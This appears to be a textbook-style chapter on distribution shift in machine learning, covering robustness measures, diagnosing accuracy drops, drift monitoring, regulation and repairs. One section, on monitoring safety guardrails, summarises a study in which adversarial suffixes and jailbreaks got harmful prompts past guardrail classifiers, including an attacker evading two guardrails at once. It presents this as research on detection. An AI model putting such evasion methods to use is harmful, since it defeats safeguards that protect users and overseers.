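In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They trained more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbours to large neural networks, and plotted each one's accuracy after a shift against its in-distribution accuracy. For ImageNetV2, a line explained 99.6% of the variation between 219 models. For satellite pictures taken several years after the training data, it explained 98.4%. Changing a model's design, training time or number of training examples moved it along the line but not off it.

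The points form a straight line only after a rescaling. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so the researchers converted each score with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution. They also showed how such a line can arise. Suppose each of two classes is a cloud of points, and a shift changes the distance between the clouds' centres by a factor α and their spread by a factor γ. It also pushes the centres in a random direction, but with many dimensions that direction will almost never match the one a model relies on. Then

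Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) ≈ (α / γ) × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy)

With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a model with 80% in-distribution accuracy scores about 72% after the shift, and one with 99% scores about 95%. Both models lie on the same line, but subtraction would make the second look twice as robust because it loses 4 points instead of 8. *Drift Happens* also calculates its decay scores by subtraction, so they have the same weakness.

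### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, had already proposed a remedy. They fit a line to ordinary models and measure how far a given model lies above it:

effective robustness = accuracy after the shift − accuracy the line predicts

If models with 80% in-distribution accuracy usually score 65% after a shift, one that scores 70% has an effective robustness of 5 points.

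Effective robustness alone is a bad basis for choosing a model. Suppose a developer produced the model above by applying a new training method to one that had scored 88% before the shift and 72% after it, where the line predicts 74%. The method raised effective robustness from −2 to 5 points but lowered accuracy after the shift from 72% to 70%. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy relative robustness, and they want a useful method to improve both measures. In one of their tests, which looks for errors among neighbouring video frames, models trained to resist adversaries averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness and −8.5 points of relative robustness. Someone who expects exactly the shift tested should choose the model that scores highest after it. Effective robustness is more useful for finding out which training methods make models robust.

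Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that few had effective robustness, meaning higher accuracy on shifted data than their accuracy on the standard test would predict. Models that resisted artificial changes, such as added blur, often didn't resist natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied data helped across several natural shifts, and it didn't always help. One network trained on 300 million Google images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

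### When the line breaks

In some tests, in-distribution accuracy barely predicts accuracy after a shift. Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in tissue images from several hospitals, then tested them on images from a new one. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new images. Differences in how hospitals stain and scan tissue probably caused most of the shift. The relation was also weak when the researchers added random noise to small pictures. A straight line explained only 44% of the variation, but it explained 93% when they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the pictures, as their theory predicts.

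The relation can even reverse. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where the models that did best in distribution did worse after the shift. In many studies, researchers choose which version of a model to test by its in-distribution accuracy, so in these cases they would discard the versions that do best after the shift without testing them on shifted data.

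The line also depends on nobody having chosen the shift with the models in mind, as an adversary would. A milder case is ImageNet-A, which includes only photos that one network, a ResNet-50, got wrong. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 score close to chance on these photos, while the scores of more accurate models rise steeply with accuracy. A single line fitted to all the models would therefore be wrong for nearly every one.

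### Models that have seen the web

The most striking exceptions were models like CLIP, which learn from captioned web pictures. They can classify ImageNet photos without training on ImageNet, and they scored far above the line on several shifted tests. Learning from captions therefore seemed to make models robust.

*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) found that the comparison can mislead when models have different training data. ImageNet isn't in-distribution for a model trained on something else, so such a model does relatively badly there. The line then predicts a low score after the shift, and an ordinary result looks impressive. The paper compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photos. The YFCC models generally looked more robust when ImageNet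 was the reference, but the ImageNet models did when the reference was held-out YFCC photos.

One solution is to predict a model's score after the shift from its accuracy on both reference sets together. With this method, in a similar comparison between models trained on ImageNet and models trained on the small pictures of CIFAR-10, the ImageNet models' average effective robustness on one shifted test fell from 3.9 points to 0.6. The advantage of CLIP-like models also shrank.

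A simpler reason why web-trained models may look robust is that their training data already included examples like the "new" ones. *LAION-C* (2025) points out that noisy and blurred pictures are common in web collections, so adding noise or blur no longer creates a shift for models trained on them. Experiments that vary the training data support this explanation. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) cites earlier evidence that randomly shrinking a training set lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, so size alone can't explain the robustness. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), changing which kinds of picture CLIP trained on strongly changed its effective robustness on sketches and artistic renditions, but hardly changed it on ordinary photos. *Quality Not Quantity* (2022) compared six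 sources of training pictures and found that none was best for every shift. For example, pictures from Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on sketches, while the RedCaps collection gave the most effective robustness on photos of objects in unusual settings.

CLIP may score well on sketches because it is robust or because it has seen similar examples. The difference hardly matters to a user whose pictures resemble the web, but someone with pictures from a factory or a hospital needs to know which it is, because a good score on sketches is weak evidence of accuracy on those. The evaluator should search the training data for close matches to the test items or, if the data are secret, collect test items created after the model's cutoff.

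Current AI agents can also be hard to compare because the best of them may all score near the top of a test. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) took a benchmark in which agents reproduce published computational results and built a new version with tasks mainly from engineering and physics. High performance carried over to the new fields, and the five best of 12 agent set-ups had statistically indistinguishable scores. But the new version has only about two dozen tasks, too few to reveal a modest difference in robustness.

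### Predicting the ranking without new data

Every method so far needs labelled data from the new setting. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) tries to rank models using only data like their training data. The idea is that a robust model should give similar answers for two pictures of the same thing, whatever the lighting or background, and different answers for pictures of different things.

For ImageNet models, they draw 2,000 pairs of photos from the same class and 2,000 pairs from different classes. A model turns each photo into a list of probabilities, one per class, and the method measures the squared distance between the two lists in each pair. The score is

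STAMP = 1 − (average distance for same-class pairs / average distance for different-class pairs)

If the averages are 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 0.75. Before the score is computed, each model's confidence is adjusted so that overconfident models don't distort the comparison. The whole calculation takes about 12 seconds per model.

They tested 27 models on 1,600 photos from Dollar Street, which show household objects from homes at different incomes. The rank correlation between the score and accuracy on these photos was 0.940, where 1 would mean an identical order. For plain ImageNet accuracy it was 0.902. The 95% interval around 0.940 runs from 0.870 to 0.972, which includes 0.902, so 27 models are too few to be sure that the score gives a better ranking. The score does seem to add information, because its correlation with accuracy on these photos was still 0.804 after the researchers controlled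 for ImageNet accuracy.

A high score doesn't mean that a model works equally well for everyone. Higher scores went with larger accuracy gains, in percentage points, on photos from richer homes than on photos from poorer ones. The score also ranked models less accurately for poorer homes (0.777, against 0.873 for richer homes). Picking a model by its score would probably raise accuracy for both groups but widen the gap between them.

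The method had no advantage on chest X-rays, where the matched pairs were two scans of the same patient and the random pairs came from different patients. Across four outside collections, its average rank correlation was 0.715, compared with 0.727 for ordinary in-distribution performance. The paper's explanation of the score is also doubtful, because it implies that the score should add more information as shifts become more severe, and the paper describes the photo results as showing the opposite. The method also assumes that the correct answers stay the same, so it can't predict a concept shift.

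### Two causes at once

Knowing which model holds up best doesn't explain why accuracy fell. Suppose two of the changes described earlier affect the spam filter together. The filter moves to the accounts department, where 60% of mail contains "invoice" instead of 20%. The gang also shuts down, so only 20% of the mail containing "invoice" is spam, instead of 70%. Accuracy is now 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.50, down from 0.90.

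| | Old answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| Old inputs | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| New inputs | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The amount of the loss attributed to the inputs can depend on whether we change the inputs or the answers first. If we change the inputs first, accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.80, and changing the answers then lowers it to 0.50. This attributes 0.10 of the loss to the inputs and 0.30 to the answers. Changing the answers first is equally correct, but attributes 0.10 to the answers and 0.30 to the inputs.

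They disagree because the causes interact. Each change alone lowers accuracy by 0.10, but together they lower it by 0.40. The extra 0.20 arises because the move triples the amount of "invoice" mail while the filter becomes much worse at classifying it. The share of such mail rises by 0.4 and accuracy on it falls by 0.5, so the extra drop is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. This part of the drop occurs only when both changes happen.

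Averaging over the two orders assigns 0.20 to each cause. Game theorists call this average a Shapley value, and it is a reasonable way to divide a drop among its causes. But it is a convention and hides the interaction between the causes, so a report should give all four accuracies in the table.

### Splitting a drop into three parts

With real data, the evaluator often can't fill in that table. If the training mail contained no Polish messages, nobody knows which Polish messages would have been spam under the old conditions. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, therefore compare old and new answers only on inputs that are reasonably common in both settings. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of an input in the old and new settings, its frequency in this shared distribution is proportional to

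p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

For the spam filter, the shared distribution has "invoice" in 36% of messages. The drop from 0.90 to 0.50 then has three steps:

| Inputs | Answers | Accuracy | Loss at this step | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 0.90 | | |
| Shared | Old | 0.86 | 0.04 | More of the familiar cases that were already hard |
| Shared | New | 0.68 | 0.18 | Changed answers |
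| New | New | 0.50 | 0.18 | Unfamiliar cases |

The evaluator trains a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, like the one that estimates the distance in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. With equal numbers of each, the evaluator weights each old example by the classifier's probability that it is new, and each new example by the probability that it is old. Examples that could have come from either setting therefore count most. Accuracy on the weighted examples gives the two middle rows. This method requires some labelled examples from the new setting, but usually fewer than training a new model would.

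The method uses one path between the two settings, so the result still depends on order. It also depends a little on the choice of shared distribution. With another definition that Cai and colleagues consider, changed answers account for 0.17 of the loss instead of 0.18. They also warn that the division between the two input terms can be arbitrary. Here, the method attributes 0.18 to "unfamiliar" cases, although a fifth of the training mail contained the word.

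### Which finding points to which remedy

Cai and colleagues tested the method on models that use American census records to predict whether someone has a job. They created a different problem in each test, then applied a remedy based on the largest or most informative part of the performance drop.

| Finding | Remedy to try | Test case | Accuracy in the new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard familiar cases became more common | Give those cases more weight in the existing training data | The training data had too many people aged 25 or under | 69% → 80% |
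| Answers changed | Add a missing input, or label new data and retrain | A model without data on education moved from West Virginia to Maryland | 61% → 70% |
| Unfamiliar cases appeared | Collect and label examples of them | The training data had nobody over 25 | 66% → 73% |

These results show that the remedies can work when the diagnosis is right. They are weaker evidence that the method finds the right diagnosis in practice, because the researchers created the problems and knew each cause. In the Maryland case, for instance, they left out education on purpose.

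The size of each part also doesn't predict how much a remedy will recover. If the spam filter's owner labels new mail and retrains, the best rule is to flag nothing, which scores 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.86. Retraining on new labels recovers 0.36 of the 0.40 lost, although the method attributes only 0.18 of the loss to changed answers. Reweighting the old mail would recover nothing, because the filter would learn the same rule.

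The method can also show why a remedy failed. Cai and colleagues examined a technique that trains a network to represent old and new satellite pictures so similarly that a classifier can't tell them apart. The drop in accuracy from changed inputs shrank, as intended, but the drop from changed answers grew, because pictures that the network now represented similarly needed different answers in the two periods. Overall accuracy after the shift was no better than with ordinary training.

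### How often the answers change

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied this decomposition to tables of census and traffic records. They studied 169 pairs of settings, mostly different American states, between which accuracy fell by more than 8 points. In 87.2% of the pairs, changed answers explained over half of the drop. The paper's introduction gives the share of pairs "primarily" explained this way as 80%. Many pairs share a training state, so they aren't 169 independent pieces of evidence, but the majority is large.

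In-distribution accuracy was a poor guide in these cases. For income-prediction models trained on data from California and tested on data from Puerto Rico, a line relating accuracy in the two places explained only 19% of the variation. For a shift created between younger and older Californians, the decomposition attributed none of the drop to changed answers, and a line explained 84%. Accuracy on the line may therefore be common in image tests partly because a photo usually contains everything needed to label it, whereas a row in a census table leaves out most of what determines a person's income.

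*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) expands the study to eight datasets and 45 training methods. The most common problem was still that the correct answers for the same inputs had changed, and methods designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) explains that such changes are difficult to handle because the old data may contain little information about the new answers. It adds outside knowledge by having a language model encode each record along with facts about the place it comes from.

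Newer tools try to diagnose a drop in more detail. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, look for the few columns of a table whose relation to the answer has changed, and report that their method finds them with few examples from the new setting. *ShapShift* (2026) uses Shapley values to trace a change in a model's predictions to particular subgroups. *TRACE* (2026) is for a developer who has retrained a model on shifted data and wants to know why accuracy on the original data changed. It bounds the change with four terms, including one for how much the inputs shifted and one for how much the old and new models' outputs differ.

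### Finding out why the answers changed

Even a detailed diagnosis only shows where the problem is. In the Puerto Rico case, the decomposition attributed 89% of the 10.3-point drop in accuracy to changed answers. Liu and colleagues then trained a separate model on each place and used a small decision tree to find the people for whom the two models' predictions differed most. These were mostly university-educated people in fields such as management, finance and education. Adding labelled data from 250 Puerto Ricans in this group to the training set helped more than adding data from 250 Puerto Ricans chosen at random.

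The tree didn't show why these people's incomes differed. The researchers guessed that language mattered, since such jobs involve a lot of communication and most Puerto Ricans mainly speak Spanish. When they added a census column on how well each person speaks English, the drop shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1.

The improvement doesn't prove that language caused the difference in income. Weak English is much more common in Puerto Rico than in California, so the column may partly have served as a proxy for where a person lived, and wages in Puerto Rico are lower for other reasons too. When Liu and colleagues used the same column for a shift from California to South Dakota, it brought no significant improvement.

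## Watching a deployed model for shift

In April 2020 the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a model that warned staff when a patient might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model, made by the health-records software company Epic Systems, had begun raising too many alerts as Covid-19 changed who was in hospital. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) say in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* that the pandemic altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This is a concept shift, because the same fever now pointed to a different illness.

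The hospital acted after nurses complained. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the same model's alerts across four health systems. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first Covid-19 case to 21% three weeks after it. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the number of patients had fallen from 10,159 to 6,634 and those who remained were sicker. The fall in patient numbers alone would have raised the share to about 14%, but daily alerts also rose, from 953 to 1,363.

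Wong and colleagues didn't measure the model's accuracy, so the extra alerts could have been false alarms or correct warnings about very ill people. A count of alerts is available the same day, but it doesn't show which alerts were correct.

### When correct answers arrive

How to monitor a model depends mainly on how soon someone learns the correct answers.

| Correct answers | What to track | Main weakness |
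|---|---|---|
| Within days | Recent accuracy, separately for each group | Small groups give noisy figures |
| Late, or only if someone pays for them | Accuracy on a random sample that people label | Slow to show a sudden drop |
| Never, or too late to help | Inputs, outputs or estimated accuracy | Can miss a concept shift entirely |

If labels arrive quickly, the owner of the spam filter can compute accuracy over a window of the latest 100 messages. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 3 points, so a fall to 80% would usually stand out. But if a tenth of the mail is in Polish, the window holds only about ten Polish messages, and their accuracy has a standard error of 9.5 points. Each group therefore needs its own window, long enough to hold a useful number of its messages.

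When labeling every message is too expensive, people can check a random sample every week. If the filter classifies 90% of a 200-message sample correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 4 percentage points either way. The sample has to include messages the filter passed as well as those it flagged, or the checkers will never see the spam it missed.

Someone who tests for a drop every day, each time accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, will almost certainly get one eventually. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give a test that allows constant checking. It raises an alarm when

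L_t > U + ε

Here U is an upper confidence bound on the error rate before release, L_t is a lower bound on the average error rate over the first t labelled examples in use, and ε is the increase the owner will tolerate. L_t is built to hold at every t at once, so if the error rate stays within the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most a chosen level, such as 5%. The test also does not respond to shifts that cause no extra errors.

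L_t concerns an average since launch, so it can be slow to reflect a recent rise in errors. If the filter misjudges 10% of its first 10,000 messages and 20% of the next 1,000, the average rises only to 10.9%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time point and stopping at the first alarm from any test. This gives up the lifetime guarantee, so the owner has to consider the average time between false alarms instead. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) also tests whether the average risk has risen too far, and aims to detect harmful shifts sooner.

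### A test that needs no labels

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data differ by more than chance would explain. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for a single number, such as the spam score a filter gives each message:

1. Save the scores of n messages from a period when the filter worked well.
2. Take the scores of the latest m messages.
3. For every possible score z, find the share of each set that scored z or less. Call these shares F_old(z) and F_new(z).
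4. Find the largest gap, D = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|.
5. Raise an alarm if D is more than about 1.36 × √((n + m) / nm), which chance alone would exceed 5% of the time.

Suppose 70% of the old messages but only 48% of the new ones scored 0.3 or less, and no other score gives a larger gap. Then D is 0.22. With 100 messages in each set, the limit is 0.19, so the test raises an alarm. With 50 in each, the limit rises to 0.27, and the same gap is too small to raise one. The test assumes that the messages are independent, which a burst of near-identical spam would violate, and that it is run only once, at a time chosen in advance.

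Pictures contain thousands of numbers, so testing them directly is harder. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of condensing pictures before testing them, using simulated shifts in two standard image collections. The best method overall ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the classifier's output probabilities. It detected 47% of the shifts when given 100 pictures and 79% when given 10,000. With 100 pictures, it detected 82% of the large shifts but only 14% of the small ones.

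A detected shift may be harmless. Rabanser and colleagues found a clear difference between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, although researchers had long treated the split as random. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly to the right, but the difference didn't hurt the classifier. To judge whether a shift is harmful, Rabanser's group suggests training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then labelling the inputs it is most certain are new. If the original model gets many of these wrong, the shift is probably harmful. This method needs few labels, but the most unusual inputs may also be the hardest, in which case the model's accuracy on them will be lower than its overall accuracy.

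### The population stability index

Lenders often use a simpler measure, the population stability index (PSI). They divide the data into bins and add up, over all bins,

(new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

The value is 0 when the shares are identical. Under a common rule, a value below 0.10 means no substantial change, and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial change. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) attributes this rule to Lewis.

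For the spam filter, the index can use one bin for messages containing the word "invoice" and one for the rest. When the filter moves to the accounts department, the share of messages containing the word rises from 20% to 60%, and the index is 0.4 × ln(0.6 / 0.2) − 0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.8) = 0.72. The table compares this with two other changes described earlier.

| Change | Mail with "invoice" | PSI | Alarm at 0.25? | Accuracy (was 0.90) |
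|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word becomes common | 20% → 60% | 0.72 | Yes | 0.80 |
| The word's meaning changes | 20% → 20% | 0 | No | 0.80 |
| Spammers drop the word | 20% → 6% | 0.19 | No | 0.76 |

The concept shift does the most damage, since all the spam gets through after it, but it does not trigger an alarm. The index is exactly zero for this shift, so changing the cutoff would not help.

A better cutoff would catch the spammers, however. Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, points out that the usual cutoffs take no account of the number of records or bins. If nothing has changed and the samples are large enough, then

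[nm / (n + m)] × PSI

follows a chi-squared distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are bins, a result Ba takes from Yurdakul and Naranjo. With two bins, chance exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time. If the old and new samples each contain 1,000 messages, the spammers' change gives 500 × 0.19, or about 96, which is far above the limit. But a rise in the word's share from 20% to 24% would also trigger this alarm. A large sample makes small changes detectable, whether or not they matter.

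Ba also warns against treating the old sample as exact. With five bins and two samples of the same size, this mistake raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 32%. Rare categories can also make the index infinite, which happens when a bin is empty in one sample but not in the other.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Many classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, which is an estimated probability that the answer is right. If these probabilities are accurate, their average over new inputs estimates accuracy without labels. In the training mail, the spam filter was right about 70% of messages with "invoice" and 95% of the others, so its confidences are 0.70 and 0.95. In the accounts department, its average confidence is 0.80, which matches its actual accuracy there.

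After the concept shift, the filter's average confidence stays at 0.90 although accuracy has fallen to 0.80. When the spammers stop using the word, average confidence rises to 0.935 while accuracy falls to 0.76, because the filter is very confident about the spam it now misses.

Neural networks are also often too confident even on familiar data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, correct for this with a method called average thresholded confidence:

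1. Measure the model's error rate on held-out examples with labels. Suppose it is 10%.
2. Find the confidence t that 10% of those examples fall below. Suppose it is 0.72.
3. Count how many new, unlabelled inputs fall below t. If 18% do, the estimated accuracy is 82%.

The estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods in tests on several image and text datasets. The method assumes that the share of inputs below t will keep matching the share of errors. Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can work for every kind of shift, because the same unlabelled inputs can have different error rates, as in the two inboxes described earlier.

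Later work has improved the estimates without removing this limit. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust confidence separately for each class, since models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. They report 43% less estimation error than earlier methods on real-world classification tasks. They mainly consider changes in how images are acquired, such as a new scanner, which usually don't change the correct answers. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) warns that confidence-based estimates become less accurate in radar when the correct answers do change. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) combines label-free monitoring with a test that runs continuously, and aims to raise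 an alarm only when errors increase.

An owner who relies on estimated accuracy should therefore label a small random sample now and then. If the estimate is 90% but people find that only 80% of the model's answers in the sample are right, the correct answers may have changed.

### False alarms

Monitoring more columns of data produces more false alarms. If 14 independent columns each have a 5% chance of a false alarm on a given day, the chance of at least one that day is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of columns, which makes small shifts harder to detect. Ba recommends the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the K columns from smallest to largest p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. It then finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k /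 K, and flags the first k columns. If the tests are independent, this keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged columns to at most 5%.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on American census records with no shift in the data. With 50 records a day, the stability index, using ten bins and a cutoff of 0.2, raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 100 records a day it raised an alarm on 29 days, with 150 on about 12, and with 200 on fewer than two. Much of this is sampling noise. By Ba's formula, ten bins and 50 records give an average index of about 0.18 even with no shift, so at least one of 14 columns will nearly always exceed 0.2.

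The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test averaged less than half a day of false alarms over the same 30 days. The maximum mean discrepancy test raised similarly few but missed nearly all the shifts that Singh introduced. A low false-alarm rate is therefore useful only alongside a measure of how many shifts the detector catches.

Singh also concludes that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the detailed results list identical numbers with and without it. The uncorrected numbers are also suspiciously low, since 14 separate tests at the 5% level should raise an alarm on around half the days.

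### Monitoring guardrails

Guardrails, the classifiers that screen a language model's inputs or outputs for harmful content, rarely receive timely labels. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests whether a monitor given only a guardrail's scores can detect a shift. It covers two small guardrails, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two large ones, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma.

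Each simulated stream began with 500 harmless prompts, then switched abruptly to 300 prompts of a new kind: paraphrased harmful requests, requests in Singlish, harmful passages inside long texts, known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions), or requests with an adversarial suffix (a string of text optimised to fool a guardrail). The monitor ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the latest 100 or 200 scores. Leong set the monitor's alarm level using streams without a shift.

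In 86.8% of 800 runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the switch and none on a matching stream without a switch. The other runs had false alarms, either before the switch or on the matching stream. With the shorter window, the alarm came about 40 prompts after the switch on average.

This result is good evidence that the test detects a change in scores, but not that it detects a failing guardrail. The new prompts were mostly harmful and the old ones harmless, so a guardrail that correctly gave the new ones high scores would also have set off the alarm. Leong says the test doesn't measure loss of accuracy. The software also cut each text to 1,000 characters, which left only the harmless opening in 200 of the 300 long texts.

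Real shifts may also affect only part of the traffic. In another simulation, the monitor detected the change 80% of the time once about 20% of prompts came from the new source. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4%, but it took about 930 prompts. When harmless prompts came from several sources, including creative writing and code, the main monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alarm level on a representative mix of prompts lowered the rate to 2.6%.

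The monitor did worst against an attack aimed at the guardrail it was watching. Leong tested 22 harmful prompts with suffixes that had made DeBERTa score them as safe. DeBERTa's monitor missed them in 38 of 40 runs, because most of the scores looked like those of harmless prompts. Llama Guard gave most of the same prompts high scores, and its monitor raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs. The software cut four of the prompts short, removing their suffixes, so this wasn't a clean test.

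Comparing two guardrails on each prompt worked better. An unusually large disagreement with Llama Guard exposed 37 of 49 attacked prompts that DeBERTa had passed, and disagreement with Text-Moderation exposed 46. But an adversary can target both guardrails. In a test with two versions of a larger DeBERTa model, an attacker with access to the internals of both evaded them on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally flagged.

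Leong also tried conformal adaptation, which adjusts a classifier's thresholds after an alarm to restore a stated error rate. The guardrail can output "harmful", "harmless", both or neither, and it abstains in the last two cases. The method aims for the output to include the correct label 90% of the time, a share called coverage. To adapt to new prompts, it gives more weight to old labelled examples that resemble them.

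This adaptation barely helped three of the four guardrails. On paraphrased requests, coverage had fallen from about 90% to between 18% and 40%. Adaptation raised it from 39.5% to 78.5% for DeBERTa, but by at most 1.5 points for the others. To estimate how closely old prompts resemble new ones, the method uses a classifier that tells them apart. The classifier used the hundreds or thousands of numbers with which a guardrail represents each prompt, and it separated the two sets perfectly. Every old example then received the same minimum weight, so the reweighting didn't help.

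Compressing each representation to 32 numbers raised coverage on the known jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong didn't repeat this on the other shifts or measure how often the guardrails abstained. The abstention rate matters because a guardrail that always output "both" would have 100% coverage but be useless.

### Who monitors, and what the law requires

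People who work with a model can notice problems that its scores don't show, as the Michigan nurses did. Finlayson and colleagues recommend that hospitals give staff an easy way to report odd predictions and put a committee in charge of acting on them. Many causes of shift are known in advance, such as a new laboratory test, an update to the records software or a merger with a rural hospital, so the committee can schedule a check for each. Before a model is used in a new setting, the committee can run it silently and compare its predictions with what happens to patients.

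Many organisations apparently do no monitoring. TechTarget's *How leaders can spot AI drift before it hurts the business* cites a 2025 survey by Pacific AI in which 48% of organisations said they monitored their deployed AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. Pacific AI sells AI governance products, so it has an interest in showing that companies need them. The figure also doesn't show how well the 48% monitor, since a yearly review and a daily test could both count.

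The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit and medical devices, to collect and analyse data on performance after release (Article 72). Article 15 requires these systems to have suitable accuracy and robustness throughout their life, including protection against poisoning and evasion. Article 10 requires their data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, taking account of the place and setting of use.

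As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so providers need to check the current legal text. Makers of medical devices already have a separate duty to monitor their products after release under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, as *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* notes. The paper adds that outside auditors might find shift detection harder because it takes technical knowledge of the product.

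American medical-device law relies more on general rules. Manufacturers must run a quality system and report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asked makers of AI devices for data that represent the intended patients and encouraged plans for monitoring performance, but such guidance isn't binding. So if a device gradually loses accuracy and nobody connects the loss to an injury or a malfunction, the manufacturer may never report it.

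## Choosing and testing a repair

A diagnosis narrows the choice of repair but rarely leaves only one option. If the correct answers have changed, for example, a developer can label new data and retrain, give the model a document containing the new rule, or pass the affected cases to people. Each option has drawbacks and can cause new failures.

| Repair | When it helps | Main cost | How it can fail |
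|---|---|---|---|
| Reweight old data | Familiar inputs changed in frequency | Less precise training | The answers changed, or the old data lack the new inputs |
| Retrain on recent data | Inputs or answers changed over time | New labels and a new model to test | The change reverses, or an adversary supplied the data |
| Add local data and labels | The model does badly in one community | Local annotators | The examples teach the test's format, not local knowledge |
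| Use a more broadly pretrained model | Inputs are unfamiliar | Computation | The answers changed |
| Retrieve current documents | Facts or written rules changed | Upkeep of the collection | Someone plants a false document |
| Train on manipulated inputs | An adversary works within known limits | Accuracy on ordinary inputs | The adversary makes a different kind of change |
| Hand uncertain cases to people | The model's confidence is still a good guide | Staff time | The model is confident and wrong |

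### Reweighting old data

Reweighting makes old training data resemble the new setting by counting some examples more than others. Under covariate shift, an example with input x gets the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

and training minimises the weighted average of the loss. Since P_old(x) × w(x) = P_new(x), and the answers for each input haven't changed, this average matches the loss the model would have on new data.

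Suppose a company's old mail includes 100 messages with the word "invoice", of which 80 went to the sales team and 20 to accounts. Spam made up 90% of the sales messages and 30% of the accounts messages. Overall, 78 of the 100 were spam, so a filter that uses only the word flags every message that contains it. Later, 80% of such messages go to accounts and 20% to sales.

| Team | Old messages | Spam among them | Weight | Weighted spam | Weighted legitimate mail |
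|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 80 | 72 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 18 | 2 |
| Accounts | 20 | 6 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 24 | 56 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | | 42 | 58 |

After reweighting, most of the "invoice" mail counts as legitimate, so the filter learns to let it through. Its accuracy on these messages rises from 42% to 58% without any new labels. But a filter that was also given the recipient's team would flag "invoice" messages sent to sales, let through those sent to accounts, and be right 74% of the time. Reweighting helps most when a model is too simple to learn the right answer for every input, and in that case adding a missing input may work better.

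Large weights also make training less precise, because a few examples dominate. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². Here it is 100² / 325, or about 31, so the 100 weighted messages give about as much precision as 31 unweighted ones.

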